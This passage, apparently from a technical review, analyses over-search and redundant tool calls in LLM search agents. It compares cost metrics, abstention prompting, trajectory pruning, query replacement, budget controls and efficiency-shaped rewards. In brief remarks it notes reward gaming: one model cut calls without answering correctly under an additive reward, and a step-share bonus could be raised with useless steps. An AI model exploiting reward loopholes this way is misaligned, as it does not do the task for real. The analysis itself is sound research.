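| **Cost per correct response** | **29,000** | **17,500** |

System A is cheaper at the paper's price of 500 tokens per search, but system B is cheaper at any price above 1,400.

Xie and colleagues base their weights on GPT-4o mini, at $0.60 per million output tokens, and a search service at $5 per thousand queries. One search then costs half a cent, as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so its weight is 8,300. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens.

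Counting each search at the higher figure of 8,300 tokens would probably reverse some of the published rankings. The published totals with search are 828 tokens per correct response for GPT-4o mini and 1,020 for o4-mini. But on the questions they got right, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.83 searches and o4-mini 0.41, so o4-mini would very likely have the lower total at the higher figure.

### Deciding whether to go on

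Xie and colleagues varied the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19. Its accuracy, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with a limit of 3. With a limit of 19, accuracy was 60.1%, and the number of tokens used per correct response had nearly doubled, from 4,661 to 9,120.

They also applied the truncation test to the searches behind each correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, so about 41% of the searches were unnecessary. The paper's figure of 70.5% is the ratio of unnecessary searches to necessary ones.

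Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also nearly tripled the tokens used per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, and slightly lowered overall accuracy. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, but correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. Xie and colleagues interpret this as more over-search, but they don't give search counts for the different effort levels, so the extra tokens could come largely from longer chains of thought.

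The results for noisy retrieval are similarly ambiguous. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with general web text that excluded it, the average cost for six models rose 3.6-fold, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. The same models scored 59.8% without search, so the web text still helped a great deal, and some of the extra searches may have been necessary to find evidence that the models would have found immediately in Wikipedia.

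Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain from answering an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. In both cases, the cost per correct response rose as the conversation grew longer. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because every turn adds to the input.

### Prompting models to abstain

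Changes to the prompt worked better than adding documents to the collection. These are averages for six models with search:

| Method | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Correct abstention (%) | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Warning that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Examples of when to abstain | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
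| Separate check of whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

A short warning raised correct abstention by 10 points, to well above the 52.5% these models reached without search. The harm from search is therefore fairly easy to offset, although the models might also have abstained more without search if given the same warning. The prompt with examples includes one for each category in the test set, so it may help less with other kinds of unanswerable questions.

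When a question lacks context, the most useful response is often to ask the user for it. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) tested whether models could choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that the tools could not answer the question. They found considerable room for improvement in the leading models of the time.

### Whether a model can judge its own need

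An agent can safely skip a search only if it can tell what it knows. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by running seven models without a tool, with compulsory tool use, and with the model free to choose whether to use the tool. They define a tool as needed if the model's answer without it falls below a set standard, and as useful if it improves the answer.

In one task, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. The score is the average share of correct claims. The percentages in brackets show how often the model searched.

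| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the best policy would have, but it gained nothing because it often searched on the wrong items. Mistral never searched and Llama always did. The last column overstates what a better policy could achieve because it uses the higher of two scores for each item, which is partly luck.

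Search sometimes made answers worse. When asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. With search, it wrote mainly about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58. On a set of short factual questions, requiring GPT-5.5 to search lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%. The search tool returned only titles and short excerpts, so an agent that opened the pages might have done better.

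When Wu, Lee and colleagues asked the models whether they needed help, the answers varied with the wording of the question and predicted actual need poorly. A small classifier that used the model's internal activations usually predicted it better. When the classifier decided whether one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model should search, the model searched on 68% of items instead of 95%, and its score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81.

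*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger signal. Sun and colleagues count a tool as necessary if the model fails without it. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, their classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The equivalent range for Wu, Lee and colleagues' search tasks was 50% to 88%. The difference is probably due in part to Sun and colleagues' use of artificial tasks, such as looking up invented events, whose difficulty is easier to recognise.

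Telling models to use tools sparingly also suppressed necessary calls. Sun and colleagues had more success when they used the classifier's prediction to begin the model's response with a sentence stating that it did or did not need a tool. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

A model that recognizes gaps in its knowledge can still run useless searches. For example, it may correctly judge that it does not know who won the 2030 World Cup, but no search can find the answer. To skip that search, it has to predict what the tool will return. Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a search would be useful, but these were much less reliable than their classifiers for whether a search was needed.

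Agents also fail to search when they need to. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined two 7-billion-parameter search agents on multi-hop questions. The agents could have answered 20.2% and 27.7% of their search queries without searching, but 63% and 34% of their non-search steps contained errors. The paper calls these errors under-search, though some may come from faulty logic rather than a missing fact.

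### Two over-search rates

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, measure over-search in two ways:

- The **question-level rate** covers only questions that the model can answer correctly without search. It is the share of these on which the model searches anyway.
- The **step-level rate** covers all searches. A search counts as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the documents it retrieves.

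Tang and colleagues describe the step-level rate as a measure of searching after the agent has enough evidence, but their appendix defines it by whether the model already knew what it searched for. In the film example, the model knows neither the director nor the birthplace, so if it has to answer each query from memory, the reworded search for the director does not count as redundant.

Their training method penalises searches that the model does not seem to need:

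1. For each question, the model makes four attempts without search and four with it.
2. If at least two attempts without search are correct, the method treats the answer as known and subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every search.
3. If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, the method finds the correct attempt with the fewest searches. It subtracts 0.05 for each search beyond that number.
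4. In all other cases, there is no penalty.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, which receive a reward of 1 before any deduction. If all four attempts without search fail, and three attempts with search succeed after two, three and five searches, those three receive rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.85.

Four attempts are a rough test of knowledge. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly without search, it will get at least two of four attempts right about 35% of the time. The method would then penalise searches on a question that the model usually gets wrong without them.

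Tang and colleagues repeat the test throughout training because the model's knowledge changes, and they add the penalties only after accuracy stops improving. When they penalised every search equally, the model learned to avoid necessary searches and training collapsed.

The table compares their method with an outcome reward for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over seven sets of questions.

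| Training | Searches per question | Accuracy (%) | Question-level rate (%) | Step-level rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 2.94 | 50.2 | 100 | 15.4 |
| SAAS | 0.97 | 48.7 | 45.9 | 6.3 |

Searches fell by two thirds and accuracy fell by 1.5 points overall. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of mostly single-fact questions, barely changed, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 57.6% to 53.6%.

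On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 3.7% of the original searches were redundant by the step-level rate, yet training removed 69% of all the original searches. Accuracy fell only from 49.2% to 45.9%, so many of the removed searches were probably unnecessary in ways that the rate does not measure, though some were probably needed.

### The case for confirmatory search

All these measures count a search as wasted if the model would have been right without it. But a search that confirms the model's answer can supply a citation, which lets a reader check the answer without relying on the model's memory. Evidence recall credits the search if it finds a page that annotators marked as relevant, whereas tokens per correctness counts only the tokens the search used.

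A search can also catch outdated knowledge, but these tests contain few opportunities for it. Tang and colleagues trained and tested their agents with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and fixed reference answers, so facts never changed and an agent had little to gain from checking whether a remembered fact was still true. OverSearchQA has a similar limitation, since accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.3 points when Xie and colleagues replaced their 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018.

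A question labelled "unanswerable" can later become answerable. While building OverSearchQA, Xie and colleagues removed a question about when a character in the television series *Outer Banks* died. The source dataset had labelled it unanswerable because the character was still alive, but later episodes could change that, and a model would have to search to find out.

Some labels are also debatable. The paper includes "Where is the star of Bethlehem located?" among its examples of harm from search. Without search, GPT-4o mini explained that the star in the Gospel of Matthew has no agreed identity. With search, it mentioned the silver star in Bethlehem's Church of the Nativity. The paper counts the second answer as a failure to abstain, but that answer is reasonable for someone planning a visit.

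Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time from memory and 99% of the time after a search that costs half a cent. Ignoring the extra tokens and delay, the search pays for itself if a correct answer is worth more than 12.5 cents. Xie and colleagues accept that no single threshold suits every use. They say quick replies matter most in casual conversation, while medical diagnosis can justify longer searches and legal research needs thorough ones.

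A confirmatory search can also replace a correct answer with a worse one, as it did for "Sky Blue". To measure the net benefit, researchers would need to test both questions whose answers have changed since the model's training and questions whose answers have not, and grade the cited sources as well as the answers.

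## Pruning trajectories and blocking repeated searches

Deleting a redundant call from a finished trajectory does not recover the resources it used. A developer can save resources only by training the agent on the shortened trajectory, intervening before the next call, or shortening the text that the model rereads on every turn. None of these methods requires a reward that penalizes calls.

### Training on pruned trajectories

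Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *WebClipper*, shorten an agent's own trajectories and train it on the result. Their main agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It attempted about 9,800 questions four times each, and they kept the questions it had answered correctly once or twice. A larger Qwen3 model then helped to prune the trajectories:

1. The Qwen3 model turns the trajectory into a graph of actions and facts. An edge runs from each fact to the actions that relied on it, and from each action to the facts it returned. If two calls return the same fact, both point to a single node.
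2. A shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest route from the question to every node. Each action costs 1 and facts are free.
3. The algorithm works backward from the answer. For each action it keeps, it also keeps every fact the action relied on. For each fact, it keeps only the action on the cheapest route. All other actions go.
4. The whole process runs three times. If at least two runs keep exactly the same actions, the trajectory goes forward. Otherwise it is discarded.
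5. Where a deletion leaves a gap, the Qwen3 model rewrites the agent's next piece of reasoning.

In the film example, the answer relies on the birthplace, which calls 4 and 5 both returned. If the agent used the result of call 4 to look for a second source, call 5 is further from the question, so the algorithm keeps call 4. Call 4 relied on the director's name, which calls 1 and 2 both returned. Those two are equally far from the question, so the algorithm keeps whichever it reached first, presumably call 1. It drops the filmography and the failed page because neither leads to the answer. Calls 1 and 4 remain, which is one of the four minimal sets.

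Whether call 5 is pruned depends on how the Qwen3 model builds the graph. The call stays if the model records "a second source confirms the birthplace" as a separate fact and links it to the answer.

The path also only approximately minimizes the number of calls, because when an action needs several inputs, the algorithm counts only the calls behind the input that took the fewest. Suppose two searches return the same fact. The first relied on the question and on a fact that took three calls to find, and the second relied only on a fact that took one call. The algorithm counts one call for the first search, because the question took none, and two for the second. It therefore keeps the first, which actually requires four calls instead of two.

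The rewriting step removes remarks that refer to pruned steps. In one example, an agent looking for the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics opens a page about the 2019 prize and then notes that this was the wrong year. If the pruned record drops the visit but keeps the remark, the agent may learn to invent failed attempts. The rewritten version goes directly from the search results to the 2020 page.

The table shows accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds for the original agent and three retrained versions. The last version also learned from trajectories in which the algorithm found nothing to remove.

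| Training data | xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 71.3%, 14.3 | 41.0%, 63.7 | 68.2%, 20.6 | 35.8%, 23.9 | 54.1%, 30.6 |
| Unpruned trajectories | 74.6%, 17.1 | 46.7%, 63.8 | 68.3%, 23.5 | 36.3%, 23.7 | 56.5%, 32.0 |
| Pruned trajectories | 71.3%, 10.8 | 42.7%, 56.5 | 68.4%, 14.4 | 35.3%, 18.6 | 54.4%, 25.1 |
| Pruned plus unprunable | 73.3%, 12.6 | 46.7%, 60.4 | 69.5%, 19.9 | 36.1%, 21.1 | 56.4%, 28.5 |

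Wang and colleagues report that pruning cut rounds by about 20% while improving accuracy. The accuracy gain seems to come from practice on successful attempts, because training on unpruned trajectories also raised accuracy, by 2.4 points (second row). Compared with the agent trained on unpruned trajectories, the agent trained only on pruned ones made 22% fewer calls and was 2 points less accurate. The mixed version matched the accuracy of unpruned training with 11% fewer calls, which is probably the fairest measure of what pruning achieved.

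Cruder methods did worse. When the Qwen3 model read each trajectory and deleted the turns it classified as redundant, the retrained agent's rounds on BrowseComp fell to 37.1 and its accuracy to 22.0%. Telling the original agent to avoid repeated checks and irrelevant information barely changed the number of rounds (62.8) and lowered accuracy to 37.3%.

### What hindsight leaves out

A pruned trajectory shows an agent's good choices without the searches that led to them. On the BrowseComp-Plus question about the mountain bluebird, an agent ruled out one state after another before it reached Idaho. The searches on other states stay in the graph only if the Qwen3 model records that later searches relied on them. Otherwise, the pruned trajectory goes almost straight to Idaho, and an agent trained on it sees the right guess without the process of elimination that produced it.

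Rewriting can make this worse, because the Qwen3 model reads the deleted steps while it writes the new reasoning. Its instructions also conflict, since they require it to include reasoning from the failed attempts that pruning removed but forbid any content missing from the remaining history.

Pruning may also remove recoveries from mistakes. If an agent finds the wrong director and later corrects itself, the answer relies only on the correction, so the pruned version would show an agent that was right the first time. The training data would then contain fewer examples of a check that exposed an error.

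In one published case, the question is how long Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The original agent repeatedly checked his record and the Moon's distance and calculated the answer for three marathons, taking more than 15 rounds. The retrained agent assumed one record time and finished in four. This is efficient if the assumption is safe, but the agent has not learned to tell when it is.

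The training data exclude questions that the agent failed on all four attempts, so the agent cannot learn from them when to give up. Training on pruned trajectories saved 30% of rounds on GAIA but only 11% on BrowseComp, where wrong runs are long and common.

### Replacing a repeated query

*DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a plug-in that intervenes just before an agent repeats a search, without changing the agent itself. The plug-in compares the content words of each new query with those of the question and every earlier query. If the overlap with any of them is at least 80%, it replaces the query with a search for a page that the retrieved pages link to. The new query combines that page's title with the first six content words of the question. A small ranking model chooses the link by predicting how many new gold passages it will bring.

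For example, an agent had to find where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. Its first search found her page, which links to Thomas Lincoln, but the agent looked into someone else and then began repeating a query. DetouR replaced the repeated query with a search for Thomas Lincoln.

Chen and colleagues tested four agents, all using 7-billion-parameter models, on 1,500 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Near-repeats made up 22% and 28% of follow-up searches, respectively. They found about one new gold passage per hundred searches, while other searches found 11 and 20.

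Near-repeats also pushed out evidence that only one search had found, because a common way of merging result lists favours passages that appear in more than one. For one agent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of questions with all the gold evidence in the final ten passages fell by 10.9 percentage points as searches continued. Leaving out the results of near-repeats reduced the fall to 0.3 points. DetouR therefore also changes how it chooses the final passages, favouring those connected by links to pages named in the question.

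With both changes, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.6% to 35.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 40.6% to 42.0% on HotpotQA. Replacing queries accounted for 1.5 and 0.6 points of these gains, respectively, and the choice of passages accounted for the rest.

The method saves almost no calls, because each replacement uses the call that the repeat would have used. In about 80% of flagged cases, none of the candidate links led to a new gold page. Skipping near-repeats instead of replacing them would save roughly one call per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, if the agent did not use the spare call for something else.

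The experiments probably exaggerate how often agents repeat themselves. Two of the four agents always made five follow-up searches, whether or not they needed them. Under its original stopping rule, one of these two answered right after the first search on 80.5% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 94.3% of HotpotQA questions, which left almost nothing to replace, though its accuracy was lower. With a stronger search tool, only 12% of another agent's calls were near-repeats, and DetouR did not improve its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The larger agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus repeated at most 5% of their queries by a similar measure.

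Word overlap can also flag a useful search as redundant. Two nine-word queries that differ only in the year share eight of ten distinct words, so DetouR would replace the later one. Such errors seem to do little harm on these benchmarks, since lowering the threshold to 60% raised accuracy by a further 0.8 and 0.4 points. Questions that compare figures across many years would be a harder test.

### Setting a budget

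A cap on calls stops necessary and redundant searches alike, so its value depends on how well the agent uses the calls it has left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, added a Budget Tracker that shows the agent, after every result, how many calls it has used and how many remain. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Version | Cap per tool | Accuracy (%) | Searches | Pages opened | Cost (cents) |
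|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 |

With a cap of 10, the agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of the untracked agent with a cap of 100 and used 40% fewer searches. That saving came from the lower cap, because when both agents had a cap of 10, the one with the tracker searched 8% more, opened 82% more pages and spent 31% more. The tracker mainly kept the agent from stopping too soon.

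Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which plans its searches and checks each proposed answer. It scored 18.7% on BrowseComp when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6% when it used the remaining budget for new attempts. The extra attempts raised the score by almost six points, although searches after a verified answer would look like over-search in any single correct run.

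Another approach is to control the next step directly. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, let an agent explore several branches at once. After each step, the same model scores how much progress the step made. If it made none, the agent has to try a different direction. The chance of continuing a branch with value V is proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, using calls or tokens, whichever is scarcer. Suppose one branch has twice the value of another. With the full budget left, the system picks the better branch two times out of three. With a quarter left, the odds are 16 to 1.

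Under this system, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% of multi-hop questions correctly with five calls. A majority vote over independent attempts reached 33.4% with 20 calls. The system normally keeps exploring until the budget runs out, even after it has an answer, so the saving again comes from setting a lower cap.

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built on this system with a controller that chooses between searching, splitting the question into parts and answering. For each option, it estimates the progress the option would bring, subtracts a penalty that grows as the budget shrinks, and divides by the resources that option would use. With a limit of two calls and 300 output tokens, the controller cut the average time per question by 27%, from 20.9 to 15.2 seconds. A version without the budget penalty took 16.5 seconds, so most of the time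 saved came from other parts of the controller.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one set of results implies a 40% improvement in the word-overlap score over Li and colleagues' system, but another, described as using the same setting, gives 11.8%. At higher budgets, BATS often did as well or better.

### Removing stale text from the context

In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) let the agent make every call but shorten the results kept in its context. They looked through 100 trajectories of a coding agent and found three kinds of waste: useless text such as long lists of passed tests, repeated text, and text the agent no longer needed, such as files it had already ruled out.

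AgentDiet uses a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, to shorten long steps in an agent's trajectory. It rewrites a step after the agent has taken two more, using the neighbouring steps as context. It skips steps of up to 500 tokens and keeps the original unless the rewrite saves more than 500 tokens. In one case, it reduced a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259 and kept the one failing test.

Across two models and two sets of programming tasks, input tokens fell by 40% to 60%, and the share of tasks solved changed by between −1 and +2 percentage points. Total cost fell by only 21% to 36%, because GPT-5 mini also costs money and changing an old step prevents the server from reusing its stored computation for the text after it.

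The number of steps stayed about the same in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 57 to 44 steps, because it had tended to repeat invalid calls when its context grew long. A shorter context can therefore prevent some redundant calls as well as reduce the computation needed for the rest.

Deleting too much has the opposite effect. When Xiao and colleagues removed every long step in full after the same delay, the agent took 14% more steps and solved 58% of tasks instead of 65%. It had to recover some of the lost information with new calls.

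The AgentDiet experiments did not include search agents, but the film example shows roughly how much pruning could save. If AgentDiet cut each eligible result from 1,500 tokens to 500, the delay would limit the cuts to the first four results. The agent would process 28,500 tokens instead of 38,500 and still make six calls. GPT-5 mini would read about 19,500 tokens to make these cuts, so any saving depends on its much lower price. Longer trajectories would benefit more, but pruning them is riskier because a name that seems irrelevant after two steps may matter twenty searches later.

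### What each method saves

| Method | What it changes | Calls | Other savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebClipper, pruned trajectories only | The agent's future behaviour | 21% fewer | 19% fewer tokens |
| DetouR | The next query | Almost unchanged | None, but higher accuracy |
| Budget Tracker, cap of 10 | The limit and what the agent knows of it | 40% fewer searches than with a cap of 100 | 31% lower cost |
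| Fang and colleagues' controller | The choice of next action | Same cap as the comparison system | 27% less waiting time |
| AgentDiet | The stored context | Mostly unchanged | 40% to 60% fewer input tokens |

Using fewer tokens does not always shorten the wait. An agent usually waits for each result before choosing its next call, so avoiding a call also avoids its delay. AgentDiet, by contrast, keeps all the calls and adds a pause whenever GPT-5 mini rewrites a step. Xiao and colleagues expect the effect to be small, but they did not measure it because the speed of commercial services varied too much. Running the two models in parallel would remove the pause.

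WebClipper is the only one of these methods that changes the model itself, so it needs no extra software after training. But collecting its training data took four attempts at each of 9,800 questions. Those 39,200 runs would have required about 784,000 calls if each took 20. The retrained agent saves about 5.5 calls per question, so it would have to answer about 140,000 questions to offset the calls used in data collection, without counting the computing time for pruning and training. Retraining would therefore soon reduce total calls for a popular search service, but might never do so for a small research group.

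## Training agents to make fewer calls

WebClipper teaches an agent to search less by training it on shortened trajectories. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead attempts questions and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, the agent gains nothing by making fewer calls. Several research groups have therefore made the reward depend on the calls as well as the answer. This can cut calls by half or more, but it can also teach an agent to skip searches it needs.

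### Why outcome rewards leave redundant steps in place

Developers train many search agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the group's average. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely. *SearchEyes* (2026) points out that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage.

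Suppose five of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. The average reward is 0.625, so each correct attempt scores 0.375 above average, whether it made two calls or nine. If one of the five repeated a search, training makes both the repeat and the search that found the answer more likely. *KnowGPO* (2026) notes that an outcome reward cannot distinguish between useful, redundant and harmful steps within a trajectory.

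Zhai and colleagues present a stronger claim as a theorem. In their model, a problem requires K successful advances. At each step, the policy (the rule by which the language model acts) tries to advance, idles or stops. Each try succeeds with probability p, and the answer is correct if the policy has at least K successes when it stops. They state that under an outcome reward, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal.

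The theorem fails as stated if the policy can observe its own progress. Let K = 3 and p = 0.5, and consider a policy that tries to advance until its third success and then stops. It needs K/p = 6 tries on average and succeeds with probability 1. No policy can get a higher expected reward, so this one is optimal, and its expected length is finite.

The proof in the appendix itself contains a counterexample. It turns any policy with finite expected length into a better one, which continues until it has K successes whenever the original would have stopped with fewer. The new policy needs access to its success count. It always succeeds, and it adds at most K/p tries on average, so its expected length is also finite.

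The error is in the step meant to show that the original policy sometimes fails. The proof assumes that if a policy makes M tries, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. This holds when the decision to stop is unrelated to the results. But the example policy makes exactly three tries only when all three succeed, while the binomial formula gives a one in eight chance that all three fail.

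A weaker result still holds for a policy that cannot see its progress. Such a policy risks stopping too soon, and every extra try reduces that risk. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, it gets all three successes 66% of the time with six tries, 98% with 12, and 99.98% with 20. Only a policy that never stops is certain to get them, and it never gives an answer. Extra steps also still carry no penalty, so a policy that idles for a hundred steps after its third success earns the same reward as one that stops at once.

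Real models are probably somewhere between these cases. Scalena and colleagues' probe could often detect from a model's activations whether the model had settled on an answer, but not reliably. When a model is uncertain about its progress, checking its work can increase its expected outcome reward. The reward therefore permits redundant steps and encourages some, but endless reasoning is not the only optimal behaviour. The theorem also assumes that progress is never lost, but Caldarella and colleagues found chains that reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. An outcome reward does discourage extra steps that abandon a correct answer.

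Zhai and colleagues recommend subtracting a penalty for each step, among other remedies. But a penalty that suits easy problems can teach a model to give up on hard ones. In their own model, with K = 3 and a penalty of 0.1 per try, the example policy earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on average, which is better than the 0 it would earn by giving up at once. With K = 10, it needs 20 tries and earns 1 − 2 = −1, so giving up at once is better.

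### Comparing each attempt with the shortest correct one

One way to allow for difficulty is to compare attempts at the same question. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, introduced a method called OTC-PO that does this. Its GRPO version finds the correct attempt with the fewest calls, n, and multiplies the reward of an attempt that made m calls by

sin(πm / (m + n))

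If the correct attempt with the fewest calls made two, it earns 1, and correct attempts with four and six calls earn 0.87 and 0.71. If a correct attempt made no calls, a separate formula gives it 1 and, with a limit of four calls, gives 0.5 to a correct attempt that uses all four. Wrong answers earn nothing, because the efficiency score is multiplied by the reward for a correct answer. When Wang, Qian and colleagues added the two instead, the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

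The experiments compared OTC-PO with Search-R1, which trains search agents with an outcome reward. They also used PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare attempts at the same question, so the PPO version of OTC-PO applies the same penalty per call to every question. Each cell shows accuracy and calls per question.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, Search-R1 | Natural Questions, OTC-PO | HotpotQA, Search-R1 | HotpotQA, OTC-PO |
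|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3%, 1.74 | 35.5%, 1.01 | 27.9%, 1.72 | 26.0%, 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4%, 1.43 | 44.4%, 1.01 | 31.2%, 1.80 | 36.5%, 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9%, 3.28 | 44.6%, 1.04 | 38.0%, 3.74 | 38.3%, 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9%, 1.70 | 44.4%, 0.99 | 34.1%, 2.11 | 36.6%, 1.01 |

The largest reduction, 68%, was measured against an unusually wasteful baseline. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent trained with PPO made more than three searches per question on Natural Questions, where most questions ask for a single fact. Wang, Qian and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when it lacked knowledge, so the reward may not account for the whole reduction.

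Tool productivity, a measure of efficiency, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. It favours agents that hardly search. An agent that is right 40% of the time with one call per question scores 0.4, while one that is right 20% of the time with a call on every tenth question scores 2. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports over 3.6 times OTC-PO's productivity on the AIME 2024 problems, with a limit of one call per problem. It also reports higher accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

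The comparison with the shortest attempt also makes OTC-PO sensitive to luck. The GRPO version keeps the lowest n it has found for a question, so n can fall during training but never rise. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer without searching and makes eight attempts without a search, there is a 57% chance that at least one is right. From then on, the method treats the question as one that needs no calls. SAAS is less sensitive to luck because it requires at least two correct answers in four attempts without search.

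### Rewarding new documents

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scores each search separately instead of counting calls. The score is the information gained from the search minus a penalty for repetition.

The method compares the retrieved documents with each gold document, using a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones. It records the highest similarity so far for each gold document, and the gain is the average improvement in these scores from the latest search. The penalty is the share of retrieved documents that earlier searches had already returned.

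In the film example, suppose each call is a search that returns three documents, and similarity is 1 for a gold document and 0 for any other. The first search returns the film's page, one of two gold documents, so it scores 0.5. If the reworded search returns two of the same documents and a new, irrelevant one, it scores −0.67. The search for the biography scores 0.5. The searches for the filmography and for a second source on the birthplace score 0 if they return only new documents. The method discourages repeated results but not new, irrelevant ones.

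The score can also penalize a necessary search. Suppose a question has four gold documents, and a search returns one of them for the first time, along with two other new documents. The search scores 0.25. If one of those two had appeared before, the score would be 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08, even though the search found evidence the answer requires.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of the score separately. These are averages of exact-match accuracy over four sets of multi-hop questions:

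| Reward | 7B model (%) | Reward | 3B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.2 | Answer reward with PPO | 18.0 |
| Without the penalty | 31.5 | Penalty added | 19.0 |
| Without the gain | 34.0 | Gain added | 29.8 |
| Without either | 32.4 | Both added | 30.0 |

With the smaller model, nearly all of the improvement came from the gain. The penalty seems to matter more with the larger model. However, removing the penalty alone did more harm than removing both parts, which suggests that some of these differences are noise. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the penalty improves search only in combination with the gain. The full method also requires gold documents for every training question, and few questions outside benchmarks have them.

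### Checking every step during training

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, avoid the need for gold documents by using language models as judges. They have the agent write its reasoning as separate steps and check each one during training:

- If the step is a search, the agent also answers the query from memory. If GPT-4.1 mini finds that answer equivalent to the conclusion the agent drew from the search, the step counts as over-search.
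- If the step does not use search, GPT-5 mini checks its facts and logic. If it finds an error, the step counts as under-search.

A correct answer in the required format earns 1 plus a bonus of 0.4 times the share of steps with neither fault. A wrong answer in the required format earns 0.2 and no bonus.

Like the step-level rate in SAAS, this check misses the reworded search in the film example, because it discourages looking up known facts but doesn't discourage looking up the same fact twice.

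The bonus depends on the share of steps that are good, so adding unnecessary steps can increase it. An attempt with two good steps and one needless search earns 1.27. If the agent adds three true but useless statements, five of its six steps count as good and it earns 1.33.

The abstract reports that over-search fell from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from agents in earlier work. The same 7-billion-parameter model, trained the same way but without the bonus, had an over-search rate of 5.2%. The gain in accuracy over that baseline is more substantial, from 61.2% to 67.2% on seven sets of questions.

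For a 3-billion-parameter model, Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding only one kind of good step:

| Bonus | Accuracy (%) | Searches that were over-search (%) | Non-search steps with errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Avoiding over-search only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Avoiding under-search only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Discouraging over-search alone made the agent slightly less accurate and more likely to rely on false beliefs. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from discouraging errors in steps without search.

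With both parts of the bonus, the agent made 1.75 searches per question, 0.70 fewer than Search-R1's 2.45. Over-search, as HiPRAG defines it, can explain little of this drop. If 6.1% of Search-R1's searches were over-searches, eliminating all of them would remove only about 0.15 searches per question. The agent must also have stopped making other searches, such as repeats or searches that it needed.

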